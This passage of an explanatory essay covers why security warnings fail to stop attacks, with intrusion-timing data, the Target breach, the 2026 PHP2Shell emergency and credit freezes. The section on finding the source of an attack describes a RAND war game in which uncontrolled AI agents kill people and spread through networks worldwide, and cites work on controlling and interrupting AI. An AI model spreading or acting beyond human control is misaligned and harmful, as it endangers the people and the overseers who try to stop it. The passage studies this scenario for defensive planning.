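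AIN's *Swiss Fighters Stay On Ground During Hijack* (2014) reports that the Swiss air force said it could have launched fighters with more warning. An earlier warning would indeed have left more time to act before the landing. But the hijacker decided when the warning came, so the Swiss controlled only their own reaction time.

Switzerland later extended the hours its fighter jets were on standby. Swissinfo (2020) reports that they were on standby from 6am to 10pm from the start of 2019, and around the clock from 31 December 2020, with two armed fighters ready to take off within 15 minutes. Full coverage required about 100 more posts and some 30 million francs a year, mostly for staff, air traffic control and operations. The 2019 hours would still have been too short for ET-702, which landed at 6:02am, two minutes after standby would have begun.

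The hijacking ended peacefully. DW's *Co-pilot behind hijacking* reports that the unarmed co-pilot climbed down a rope from the cockpit window, ran towards the police and identified himself as the hijacker. He wanted asylum. Swiss fighters would probably have made no difference. Even if he had meant to crash the plane, they could have done little except watch it or shoot it down. Switzerland had prompt, accurate knowledge of the hijacking but no response of its own, though the case is not evidence that this lack of response caused harm.

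### A model of repeated attacks

Farhang and Grossklags (2017) open *When to Invest in Security?* with the hijacking and turn Schwartau's idea into a game. They count the time the co-pilot needed to seize the plane and reach Geneva as protection time. His announcement made detection time very short, but the Swiss air force's reaction time was far too long.

In the game, an attacker and a defender compete for control of something valuable, such as a server, over an unlimited period. The attacker attacks every *a* days, and each attack takes *p* days to succeed. The defender checks the server every *c* days. A check takes *d* days to reveal a successful attack, and making the server safe again takes another *r* days. Each side tries to maximize its share of time in control, minus the costs of attacks, checks and repairs. Neither knows exactly when the other will move.

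If the defender checks often (*c* is no more than *a − p − d − r*), the share of time for which the defender has control is:

*(a − c/2 − d − r) ÷ a*

After an attack succeeds, the attacker controls the server for an average of *c/2 + d + r* days. This is half the interval between checks, plus the time the defender takes to detect the intrusion and repair the server. The formula no longer includes protection time because this period is the same however long the attack took to succeed.

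If the defender checks rarely (*c* is at least *a + p + d + r*), the share becomes:

*(a/2 + p) ÷ c*

Here, detection and reaction times don't affect how long the defender keeps control. After each repair, the defender has control for an average of *a/2* days until the next attack starts, and then for the *p* days the attack needs to succeed. The attacker then controls the server for the rest of the long wait until the next check, and finishing the repair a day earlier only makes the next successful attack come a day earlier.

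Suppose attacks start every 30 days and take 3 days to succeed, while detection takes 2 days and repair takes 1. The defender's share of control is then as follows.

| Change made by the defender | Checks every 10 days | Checks every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 30% |
| Halves detection and reaction times | 78% | 30% |
| Doubles protection time | 73% | 35% |

A company that rarely looks for intruders gains nothing from a faster response team, and Farhang and Grossklags conclude that it should spend only on protection. It could also check more often. In the table, checking every 10 days instead of 60 improves the share far more than either purchase, but whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a check. For a defender who checks often, the best interval is √(2 × *a* × the cost of a check), with the cost measured in days of lost control. If a check costs as much as losing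 the server for one day, the defender should check about every eight days.

Farhang and Grossklags deliberately make their game hard for the defender, who can never detect an attack in progress. This assumption fits a stealthy intruder in a computer network but not ET-702, where the authorities knew about the hijacking while the plane was still in the air. Because the defender always learns too late to prevent the takeover, the formulas measure exposure over a long contest and can't be used to judge whether a particular warning came in time. The game also assumes that a check always finds the intruder and that attacks come at regular intervals, though a capable adversary has good reason to avoid regular timing.

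Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of 5,856 data breaches to see how long these stages take in practice. Only 150 of the hacking and malware cases had an exact discovery time, which averaged 198 days and ranged from ten hours to six years. Only five had an exact time for the first theft of data. Four of those five also had a measurable discovery time, and in all four the data was stolen before anyone noticed the breach. In one case the theft came after 2 days and the discovery after 15. In another, the theft came after two months and the discovery after a year. P was smaller than D for these four victims, so even an instant reaction would have come too late. This is a very small sample, and the researchers themselves call the timing data insufficient for firm conclusions.

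### Intrusions measured in 2025

Security firms have much more data of this kind. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, carried out during 2025. CrowdStrike (2026), a company that monitors its customers' computers for intruders, published figures for the same year. They time different parts of an intrusion:

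| Measure | What it times | Figure for 2025 | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | From entry to discovery | Median 14 days; 122 days for espionage | Mandiant |
| Hand-off time | From entry to the point where one criminal group passes its access to another | Median 22 seconds | Mandiant |
| Time to exploit | From the release of a patch to attackers' first use of the flaw | Mean of about −7 days | Mandiant |
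| Breakout time | From the first compromised machine to another | Mean 29 minutes; fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |

*Dwell time* is how long an actual intrusion goes undetected. The median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, which Kutscher thinks probably reflects attackers' growing skill at avoiding detection. For North Koreans who take IT jobs as a way into companies, he gives a median of 122 days. Fourteen days is nearly 700 times the average *breakout time*, which is how long an intruder takes to begin spreading. This ratio is very rough because the two figures come from different sets of cases, but it suggests that most victims learn of an intruder long after the spread has begun.

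A short dwell time can also mean that the attacker has finished. Ransomware criminals announce themselves, so the quickest discoveries may include some of the worst outcomes. Kutscher describes spies' malware that went unnoticed on network equipment for nearly 400 days, in organisations that commonly keep their records for 90. If an organisation with a 90-day limit discovers a spy after 122 days, it deleted the records of the break-in about a month earlier, and the warning comes too late even to show how the intruder got in.

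The negative time to exploit means that attackers were using flaws before the software's makers released a patch, so a company that installs every patch within an hour of its release can still be a week late. The figure is an estimated mean, though, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull it well below zero. Attackers may not have had a week's start on the typical flaw.

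Hand-off time has changed the most. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to others, who steal data or install ransomware. The median interval between entry and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An analyst who dealt with every minor malware alert within four hours would have acted before the hand-off in more than half of the 2022 cases, but in fewer than half of the 2025 cases. The interval has shrunk because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, so that the second can begin as soon as it connects. This also makes the 22-second figure less alarming than it looks, because the second group may not start work at once. Kutscher still advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent and to remove the intruder before anyone begins operating by hand, which assumes that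 some time remains.

### A response budget

A defender can add up the stages of a response and compare the total with these figures. In his example of a company network, Schwartau sets P to zero because nobody has measured how long a firewall or password can keep an attacker out. The intrusion detector takes 10 seconds, notifying the person on duty takes 2 minutes, that person takes 5 minutes to reach a place where they can act, and fixing the problem takes another 2 minutes. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

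| What the attacker does | Time after entry | When the response takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks out, on average | 29 minutes | 19 min 50 s before |
| Begins copying data, in one intrusion CrowdStrike saw | Within 4 minutes | At least 5 min 10 s after |
| Breaks out, in the fastest case | 27 seconds | 8 min 43 s after |
| Hands over access, at the median | 22 seconds | 8 min 48 s after |

Against the fastest breakout, this company would have 17 seconds left after detecting the intruder. No one can receive a message, reach a keyboard and shut off a machine in that time, so only an automatic response authorised beforehand could be fast enough. The budget is also optimistic about how quickly people respond. Schwartau says he allows five minutes for reaching a keyboard to avoid embarrassing his audiences, and that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours (the time from five o'clock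 on Friday afternoon to nine on Monday morning).

In the first row, the average intruder takes three times as long as the response, but many intruders could still be faster than the defender. Suppose ten intruders break out after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 25, 60 and 170 minutes. The average is 29 minutes, yet a response that takes 9 minutes and 10 seconds comes too late for six of them. If all ten had taken between 25 and 33 minutes, the average could also have been 29, and the defender would have beaten every one. The company needs to know the share of intrusions that are faster than its own response, and it can't get that from the average or the record.

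Averaging the defender's response times is just as risky. If a team responds in nine minutes on weekdays but takes two days at weekends, the average is wrong for both, and a capable adversary will attack at the weekend, when the team responds most slowly.

A defender who is too late to keep an intruder from breaking out to a second machine may still have time to limit the damage. The intruder may not yet have found the valuable files, or copied or locked them, so the defender may be able to stop ransomware from reaching the other computers or the backups. Harm can also come before any breakout. Kutscher describes spies who sit on a network device and read passwords and sensitive data as they pass through, without needing to move deeper into the network. A defender can respond to such spies within the breakout time and still be too late.

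Both firms sell protection against the attacks they measure, so alarming figures help their sales. Their cases are not a random sample of intrusions. Mandiant counts only the incidents it investigated, which probably leaves out many that companies quickly stopped themselves. Neither firm can time an intrusion that nobody has found, so the true dwell time of spies may be longer than 122 days. The firms also disagree about the cause. CrowdStrike calculates that breakouts were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes, and credits AI with speeding up the attackers. Kutscher agrees that attackers are using AI but thinks most successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from ordinary human and organisational failures. The figures are good evidence that some intrusions move too fast for any human response, but much weaker evidence of how common those intrusions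 are.

A company can measure its own response time more reliably. For nuclear sites, the IAEA suggests timing the responders against the limit in the security plan and recording a pass or fail. The Swiss air force would have passed such a test at 10 a.m. but failed it at 6 a.m., so a company should run its own test when the fewest people are on duty.

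## Make sure an alarm leads to a decision that stops the attack

A response team that can act within minutes still has to decide to act. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target raised alarms about two days before intruders began sending out customers' card details. That was ample time to remove the intruders' program from a server, but nobody did, and the intruders took the details of about 40 million cards.

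For an alarm to stop an attack, somebody has to believe the alarm, work out where the attack is coming from, have the authority to interrupt it, reach controls that still work, and manage without whatever they shut off. If each of these five conditions were met 90% of the time, independently of the others, a timely alarm would stop the attack only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), however good the sensor was.

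### Why staff stop believing alarms

Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, and ten of them are hostile. The company's detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The detector raises about 1,010 alarms, and only about 1% of them are real. Harmless events outnumber hostile ones by 100,000 to one, so false alarms far outnumber real ones even though both error rates are very low. Overlooking this imbalance is what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

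Axelsson (1999) applied the point to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, two attempted intrusions a day and one security officer who also has other duties. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten of the day's million records. Even a detector that missed nothing would have to flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

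Changing the numbers in the first example shows where improvement would help.

| Hostile events caught | Harmless events flagged | Alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,010 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,010 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 110 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 20 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 17 | 41% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the detector in the top row needs 21 analysts working eight-hour days. One analyst could check all the alarms from the detector in the bottom row in a morning. The bottom-row detector misses three hostile events in ten, but the company would probably stop more attacks with it because somebody would look at every alarm.

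Axelsson believed that if few alarms were real, the security officer would learn to ignore all of them, even with time to check each one. He had no experiment to support this, but he noted that burglars have long known to defeat electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to false ones. Bruno's trick on the stormy night works for the same reason, though he caused the false alarm himself.

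The problem has persisted since 1999. A survey of research on security teams, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. By contrast, *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical large company gets more than 17,000 alerts a week, of which just over half are false. The two figures probably measure different things, since an alert can correctly identify a suspicious event that isn't part of an attack. *Cutting the Fuse* also describes detectors that correctly flag an attack but give the analyst thousands of unranked items without indicating which one to block.

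A second detector can make an alarm far more credible. Suppose another product, with the same error rates, examines the 1,010 events that the first one flagged. It flags 9.8 of the 9.9 real ones and one of the 1,000 false ones, so an event that both products flag is real 91% of the time. This works only if their errors are independent, and an unusual but harmless program might set off both.

Even then, a defender needs a rule for when to act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. A simple rule is to act when the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, is greater than the cost of acting. If the chance is 1%, a check that costs 50 is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss of more than 5,000, while shutting down a system at a cost of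 20,000 is worthwhile only if it would prevent a loss of more than two million. An analyst can therefore be right to spend ten minutes checking an alarm that he or she thinks is almost certainly false.

### The alarms at Target

The intruders entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, using a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, describes what followed. By 30 November most of the company's tills were running malicious software that copied card details as customers paid. That day the intruders installed another program on a Target server to send the details out, and a FireEye detection system raised an urgent alert. The intruders installed newer versions around midnight on 2 December, which set off more alerts. Target's antivirus software, from a different company, had already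 detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

The attackers began sending the data out on 2 December and continued for two weeks. Target's executives testified that they did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December, twelve days after the first FireEye alert.

Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told senators that the security systems had detected some of the activity and that staff at the company's security centre had evaluated it, according to the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*. He said the company was now asking hard questions about their judgement. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff accept that analysts might have taken it for a false alarm if the system went off often. How bad a mistake this was depends on how many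 similar alerts the team was handling, which the staff report does not give. Still, because two products agreed, this server was a much better candidate for a closer look than most.

FireEye's software could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) quotes a Reuters report in which two experts said the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the software sometimes flagged harmless data as malware and held up a business's email and web traffic. The article also describes a breach at Neiman Marcus, another retailer, where staff dismissed almost 60,000 alarms as false.

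Deleting the program on 30 November would not have removed the intruders, who had been inside for 18 days and had infected the tills. They would probably have tried another way to get the data out, but the deletion would have delayed them and given Target a reason to search the rest of the network. Some details may be wrong because the Senate staff worked from press accounts and outside analyses before Target had finished its own investigation. But the central fact, that alarms came before the theft and did not lead anyone to interrupt the attack, is consistent with Mulligan's testimony.

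### Finding the source and the authority to act

To cut an intruder off, a company needs to know which machine or account the intruder is using, but it usually doesn't need to know who the intruder is. A government considering retaliation does need to know that.

The research organisation RAND explored this difficulty with an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format in which ten to sixteen participants play senior US officials advising the President over two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems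 worldwide.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they thought an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. These plans conflict, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week.

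Participants did find some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A defender can start with measures like these before identifying the attacker.

In all four runs, participants doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines on a large scale. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that make and run them, some of which were abroad. Many thought existing capabilities were not enough to respond to such an attack. They thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if AI agents were behind the attack, given how far the agents had spread in the story.

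A role-played exercise can show what people in charge ask for, which of their plans conflict and what they assume somebody else can do. It is good evidence that the plans for different culprits conflict, because they did so in different groups. It can't show how likely such an attack is, whether a shutdown would work or what officials would do with real lives at stake. RAND wrote the unknown attacker and the spread of the agents into the story, so the participants' interest in attribution and their pessimism are partly reactions to the script. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former government officials. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future groups a quick way to identify the attacker, which would better test how much attribution helps.

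Authority can be missing in much smaller organizations too. The PHP Foundation supports the programming language PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation found a serious flaw in the language in 2024 and stalled for months because it could not agree on a fix. In October 2026 that flaw was one of two behind a worldwide emergency. The foundation had known about the flaw for two years but had no way to settle the disagreement.

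Inside a company, the person who sees the alarm may also be afraid to act on it. An analyst has a good reason to wait if their manager would blame them for a needless shutdown in the busiest shopping week, but they would share the blame for a breach with many others. The company can change this by naming someone on each shift who may disconnect a system without asking permission, and by accepting in advance that some disconnections will be unnecessary.

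### Automatic halts and deliberate decisions

Some organisations decide in advance who or what has the authority to act on an alarm. American stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, except late in the trading day. They did so on four days in March 2020. In a nuclear power station, automatic equipment pushes control rods into the reactor when readings such as power or pressure pass a set limit, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. Many reactors require two of four sensors to agree, so a single faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

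People made these decisions too, but earlier, when they had time to argue about the limits. However, the rule can't adjust for anything its designers left out. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. It closed them on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended it that week. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before the halt could stop them, which made prices fall faster.

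We can return to the 1,010 daily alarms and assume that ten are real attacks. An automatic halt isolates one machine, costs 20 in lost work and always stops the attack. Alternatively, an analyst can check each alarm at a cost of 5 and halt only the machines under attack, but half the attacks succeed before the analyst finishes checking. The table compares the total daily costs, including losses from attacks.

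| Situation | Halt on every alarm | Check first | Ignore every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack costs 10,000 | 20,200 | 55,250 | 100,000 |
| An attack costs 2,000 | 20,200 | 15,250 | 20,000 |
| An attack costs 500 | 20,200 | 7,750 | 5,000 |
| An attack costs 10,000 and a halt costs 200 | 202,000 | 57,050 | 100,000 |
| An attack costs 10,000 and only a tenth succeed during the check | 20,200 | 15,250 | 100,000 |

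Automatic halts are better when the harm comes too fast for a person to judge the evidence and a mistaken halt does little damage and is easy to undo. A person should make the decision when the halt would itself do serious damage, or when the evidence needs interpretation and there is time to interpret it. In the third row, the company does best by ignoring the alarms, so a team that ignores them is not necessarily careless.

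The table leaves out attackers who want to cause a halt. If a shop's website shuts down whenever it receives suspicious traffic, a competitor can shut it down by sending some. It's much harder to trigger a reactor's automatic shutdown by faking the pressure inside it. An automatic halt therefore needs a trigger that outsiders can't easily set off, or an effect so limited that they gain little by setting it off.

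The two approaches can also be combined. A short automatic halt can give people time to decide whether to extend it, which is roughly the purpose of the exchanges' 15-minute halt. Target could have let the software quarantine a suspicious program on one server for an hour, which would have been much less disruptive than deleting everything it flagged.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In August 2026 researchers at the security company Calif, with help from an AI model, found two flaws in PHP, now known as PHP2Shell. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, an attacker could use them to bring a site down or to read passwords and other data from the server's memory. On some server configurations, the attacker could also control the whole machine. PHP's developers planned to publish the fix and the details together, but the details leaked two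 days early. The developers warned the public on Tuesday 20 October and rushed out the fix the next day.

In between, website owners knew about the danger but had no update to install. Cybersecurity agencies in Europe, Australia, Japan and Britain advised them to update as soon as they could or take their sites offline until then. The Business Times' *Government websites in Europe go dark as software flaw sparks security scramble* quotes the researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who feared that with AI "exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale".

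Many owners took services offline without waiting for proof of an attack. The BBC took down some web portals. Finland's state IT centre shut the government's public web services although it had seen no attempt to exploit the flaws. A British minister told the House of Lords that the main effect on government digital services came from the precautions themselves, according to The National's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026).

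The Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia Cloud Services* (2026) explains why the organisation behind Wikipedia closed its cloud services, where volunteers run their own tools. Volunteers are responsible for updating their own software, so the foundation could not guarantee that all of them had installed the fix. The tools also share resources, so one vulnerable tool could endanger the rest. The foundation had the power to switch everything off even though it lacked the means to repair everything centrally.

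In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks the whole industry whether this was an overreaction. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro found reports of millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. A working attack needed details of how each server's memory was arranged, which an outsider can't easily learn without crashing the program. Some experts concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

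The closures may have kept the count low, because attackers could not break into sites that were offline. An attacker who only read a server's memory may also have left little evidence. The owners had to decide on 20 October, when they knew that the flaws were serious and the details were public, but not how hard the flaws would be to exploit. Closing was sensible for a site that could go offline for a day with little disruption, even if an attack was unlikely. The case for closing is weaker for services that people urgently needed. The security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that the real problem was poor information, which left people unable to judge their own risk.

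Some defenders found a less drastic measure than closing. Chik, in *A Defense-in-Depth Response to PHP2Shell*, describes how his employer, the internet company Akamai, filtered traffic to its customers' sites. By the time the flaws became public, a new rule was raising alerts on suspicious requests without blocking them. Akamai's staff checked and adjusted the rule, then switched it to automatic blocking in less than four hours. This is the company's own account of its product, but the sequence is sound because the staff could see which harmless requests the rule would block before they turned blocking on.

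When details of a flaw in the programming language Java leaked in November, its developers released a fix the same afternoon. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that owners who could not update at once could interrupt the attack and keep the service running by restarting Java with a setting that disabled the faulty component.

### Keeping the controls out of the attacker's reach

A defender may make the right decision but find that the attacker controls the tools needed to carry it out. Some Palo Alto Networks firewalls run PHP on the web server that administrators use to manage them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part, But its Just the Start* describes an attacker who combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take complete control of these firewalls. Inside one network with links to the US government, the attacker recovered a password from the firewall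 management server, used it to list the organisation's user accounts, and then tried passwords on all of them. An administrator who tried to block this attacker with the firewall would have been relying on a machine the attacker already controlled.

The same article describes an attack on Zeabur, which hosts other companies' software. During the attack, staff rightly replaced a stolen digital key, which should have locked the attacker out. But the next scheduled backup copied the new key to a place the attacker could read, and the attacker used it a few hours later.

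For each control, a defender can ask whether an intruder with full administrator rights on the main network could disable, watch or delay it. If so, the defender needs a second control that does not depend on that network. This might be a switch that physically cuts a cable, an administrator account with separate passwords on a separate machine, or a phone line for calling the people who must act. Some of RAND's participants similarly wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines, and one group pointed out that the rogue AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks officials needed to coordinate a response.

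Independent controls also create risks. A switch that lets a government turn off every delivery robot in a country would be a tempting target for an attacker, and participants in two of the RAND runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that someone must operate on site is harder to misuse from a distance, but it takes longer to reach. A site with thousands of machines may need a remote switch for speed and a physical one in case the remote switch fails.

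In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define control over AI as the combined capacity to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. They analyse recovery separately but warn that control and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. The warning also applies to ordinary networks. If the tools for disconnecting and restoring machines both need the same login server, an attacker who takes over that server disables both.

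### Managing without the system

Stopping a system can be easier than keeping it safe afterward. In March 2011, an earthquake triggered an automatic shutdown that successfully stopped the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. But reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so pumps have to keep cooling it. A tsunami flooded the backup generators, the cooling failed, and all three cores melted.

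A *fallback* is a substitute that people can use while a system is shut off. Several Dutch organisations had one during the PHP emergency. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws closed its website and app but kept reporting on television and social media, according to Hart van Nederland's *LIVE*. The website of DigiD, the login Dutch residents use for government services, was unavailable for most of the day. Its login screen kept working for other sites, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Website DigiD weer toegankelijk*, so the closure disrupted far less than it could have.

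Other defenders lost things they needed to handle the emergency. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws. When the Wikimedia Foundation closed systems, volunteers lost their tools against abuse, and the foundation lost its documentation and the system it uses to test software. These closures may have been right, but a defender should keep its emergency instructions somewhere that stays available when it shuts systems down.

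Having a fallback also makes it worthwhile to act on much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose an attack on a hospital's booking site would cost 100,000, and closing the site for a day would cost 20,000 in missed appointments. Closing is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack that day is above 20%. If letting patients book by phone reduces the cost of closing to 2,000, closing is worthwhile at any chance above 2%. The hospital also loses less when the alarm is false.

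The Dutch technologist Bert Hubert made the same comparison without the numbers in EenVandaag's *Lek in programmeertaal PHP*. If a shoe shop closes its site, he said, people can buy shoes another day, but closing a hospital's site is serious because patients make appointments there.

A fallback also has to be free of the original weakness. A spare web server would not have helped in October if it ran the same version of PHP. Staff also need to have used the fallback, since a phone line can replace a booking site only if someone is there to answer it.

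DigiD is hard to replace because taxes, benefits, health insurance and medical portals all depend on it. Its operator takes it offline for up to six hours at a time for maintenance. Biometric Update's *DDoS attack on DigiD exposes fragility of Dutch government login backbone* (2026) reports Hubert's claim that these outages cause immediate problems overnight for out-of-hours doctors and emergency departments. If he is right, officials who saw an attack on DigiD during the working day would have a strong reason to leave it running.

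## Give a warned person something effective to do

Finland's state IT centre could act on the PHP warning because it ran the servers. Most people who receive a security warning have much less control, because the warning is about a company's database or a phone that someone else has broken into. It helps them only if they know of an effective action that they can afford and take safely.

### What breach notices tell people

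A data breach notice is a letter or email from an organisation telling someone that it has lost control of their personal data. Every US state requires these notices, and they have become routine. In a survey for the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026), 80% of 1,040 people had received at least one in the past twelve months, and nearly 40% had received three to five. The centre's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026) counts more than 471 million notices in the first half of 2026, more than the population of the United States.

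In 2020, nearly every organisation explained in its notices how the attack had happened, but in 2025, 70% of notices did not. The centre's president, James Lee, told CBS News that notices also often arrive months after a breach, sometimes when criminals have already used the data. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) describes how the health payments company Change Healthcare made its final notification twenty months after a ransomware attack, confirming that the breach had affected 192.7 million people.

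Recipients most need to know which data the thieves took, because the right response depends on it. A leaked password or card number is fairly easy to deal with. Once the owner changes the password or the bank issues a new card, the stolen copy stops working. An American's Social Security number is much harder, because employers, lenders and the tax authorities use it to identify someone for life, and the government rarely issues a new one. A date of birth can't change at all. Nobody can get the stolen copies back, and thieves can wait years before using them, so the owner can only try to make the Social Security number less useful to them.

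### What a credit freeze can block

A credit freeze gives a warned person an effective defense against thieves who try to borrow in their name. Before approving a loan, a lender usually checks the applicant's file at a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. A freeze stops the bureau from releasing the file, so the lender normally turns the application down, even if it comes from the file's real owner. Owners who want to borrow have to lift the freeze first. They also have to freeze their files at all three large US bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), because they can't know which one a thief's lender will use.

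A credit freeze does not protect existing bank accounts or credit cards. It also doesn't stop a thief from claiming a tax refund in someone else's name, since tax authorities don't check credit files. With a fraud alert, which is weaker, lenders are supposed to verify an applicant's identity more carefully, but some don't.

In 2017, intruders stole the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of about 147 million people from Equifax. Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues (2018) interviewed 24 Americans for *I've Got Nothing to Lose* about four months after the company announced the breach. They advertised the study as being about personal finance to avoid attracting mainly people who were worried about Equifax. Twenty of the 24 knew that a credit bureau had been breached, and 19 named identity theft as a likely result, but 14 of the 24 had done nothing to protect themselves.

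Half the participants thought a credit freeze meant freezing a credit card. Some assumed that thieves would go after richer people, and six felt reassured because nothing bad had happened yet. Others objected to the fee, which at the time was typically $5 to $10 per bureau to place a freeze and the same again to lift it. Only one participant had paid to freeze her file at all three bureaus after the breach. News reports made people aware of the breach but seldom led them to act, while four participants followed advice from someone they trusted, such as a colleague or a security expert.

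Twenty-four interviews can show the kinds of reasons people have, but not how common each one is. Credit records better show how many people acted. Blascak and Toh (2026), in *Does Experience Matter?*, examined anonymised Equifax records for about 12 million people. The share with an active freeze rose fourfold, from 0.7% before the breach announcement to 2.8% afterwards. But the breach had exposed more than 70% of American adults, so the great majority of them still had no freeze.

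People who had already been victims of serious fraud were more likely to place a freeze. So were people in states where a 2015 breach at the health insurer Anthem had affected more than a quarter of the population. Blascak and Toh suggest that the earlier breach had taught people how to protect themselves, which made it easier to act the second time. They inferred who was in the Anthem breach from where people lived, so the evidence is fairly rough. But it fits the interviews, in which only three people could correctly describe a fraud alert, and all three had learned about it through an earlier breach.

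Declining to pay for a freeze was not obviously a mistake. In 2014, identity theft victims who lost money lost $1,343 on average. Freezing all three files cost $30, at $10 a bureau, so a freeze was financially worthwhile only if it had more than about a 2% chance of preventing a loss of that size. Counting the distress and hours of phone calls that identity theft causes would make a freeze more worthwhile.

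Price is no longer a good reason to leave credit unfrozen, since Congress made freezes free nationwide after the Equifax breach, as the campaign group Fair Share recounts in *Protect your data, control your credit*. Uptake still seems low. More than three-quarters of the 1,050 adults in a survey reported by the Identity Theft Resource Center in early 2022 said they were familiar with freezes, but only 3% had placed one after receiving a breach notice. LendingTree's *Just 17% Have Frozen Their Credit Reports and/or Set Up Fraud Alerts* gives a higher figure, based on more than 940,000 credit reports, but it includes people who had only a fraud alert.

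The centre now advises Americans to assume that thieves already have their data and to freeze their files without waiting for a notice. A later notice about a stolen Social Security number helps someone who takes this advice very little, just as a warning did little to help an account owner who would have locked the account anyway.

### Whether notification laws reduced identity theft

Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's breach notification law, the first in the country, wrote that a consumer who knew he was vulnerable "will thus be equipped to protect himself". He also hoped the law would give organisations an incentive to improve their security. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, tested whether identity theft fell after states passed such laws, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all fifty states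 between 2002 and 2009. Because states passed their laws at different times, they could compare the change in a state after its law took effect with the change over the same period in states without one. This comparison controls for permanent differences between states and for trends that affected the whole country.

Romanosky and colleagues estimated that data breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. In a working version of the paper, they put the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When they used complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of total complaints, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an earlier draft, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of 2%.

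The researchers measured all reported identity theft, including theft that began with a stolen wallet, although they describe their result as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches. By the figure they cite, company breaches caused at most 30% of known cases. If the laws affected only those cases, a 5.7% fall in the total means theft caused by breaches fell by at least 19% (5.7 ÷ 30).

Consumers' own precautions can hardly explain a fall that large. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. Even if 10% had taken a measure that halved their risk, theft caused by breaches would have fallen by only 5%. Either somebody else was also responding to the notices or the estimate is too high. The estimate could also be too low, because a law that makes people more aware of identity theft may lead more of them to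 report it. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting newspaper articles on the subject, and their result held up.

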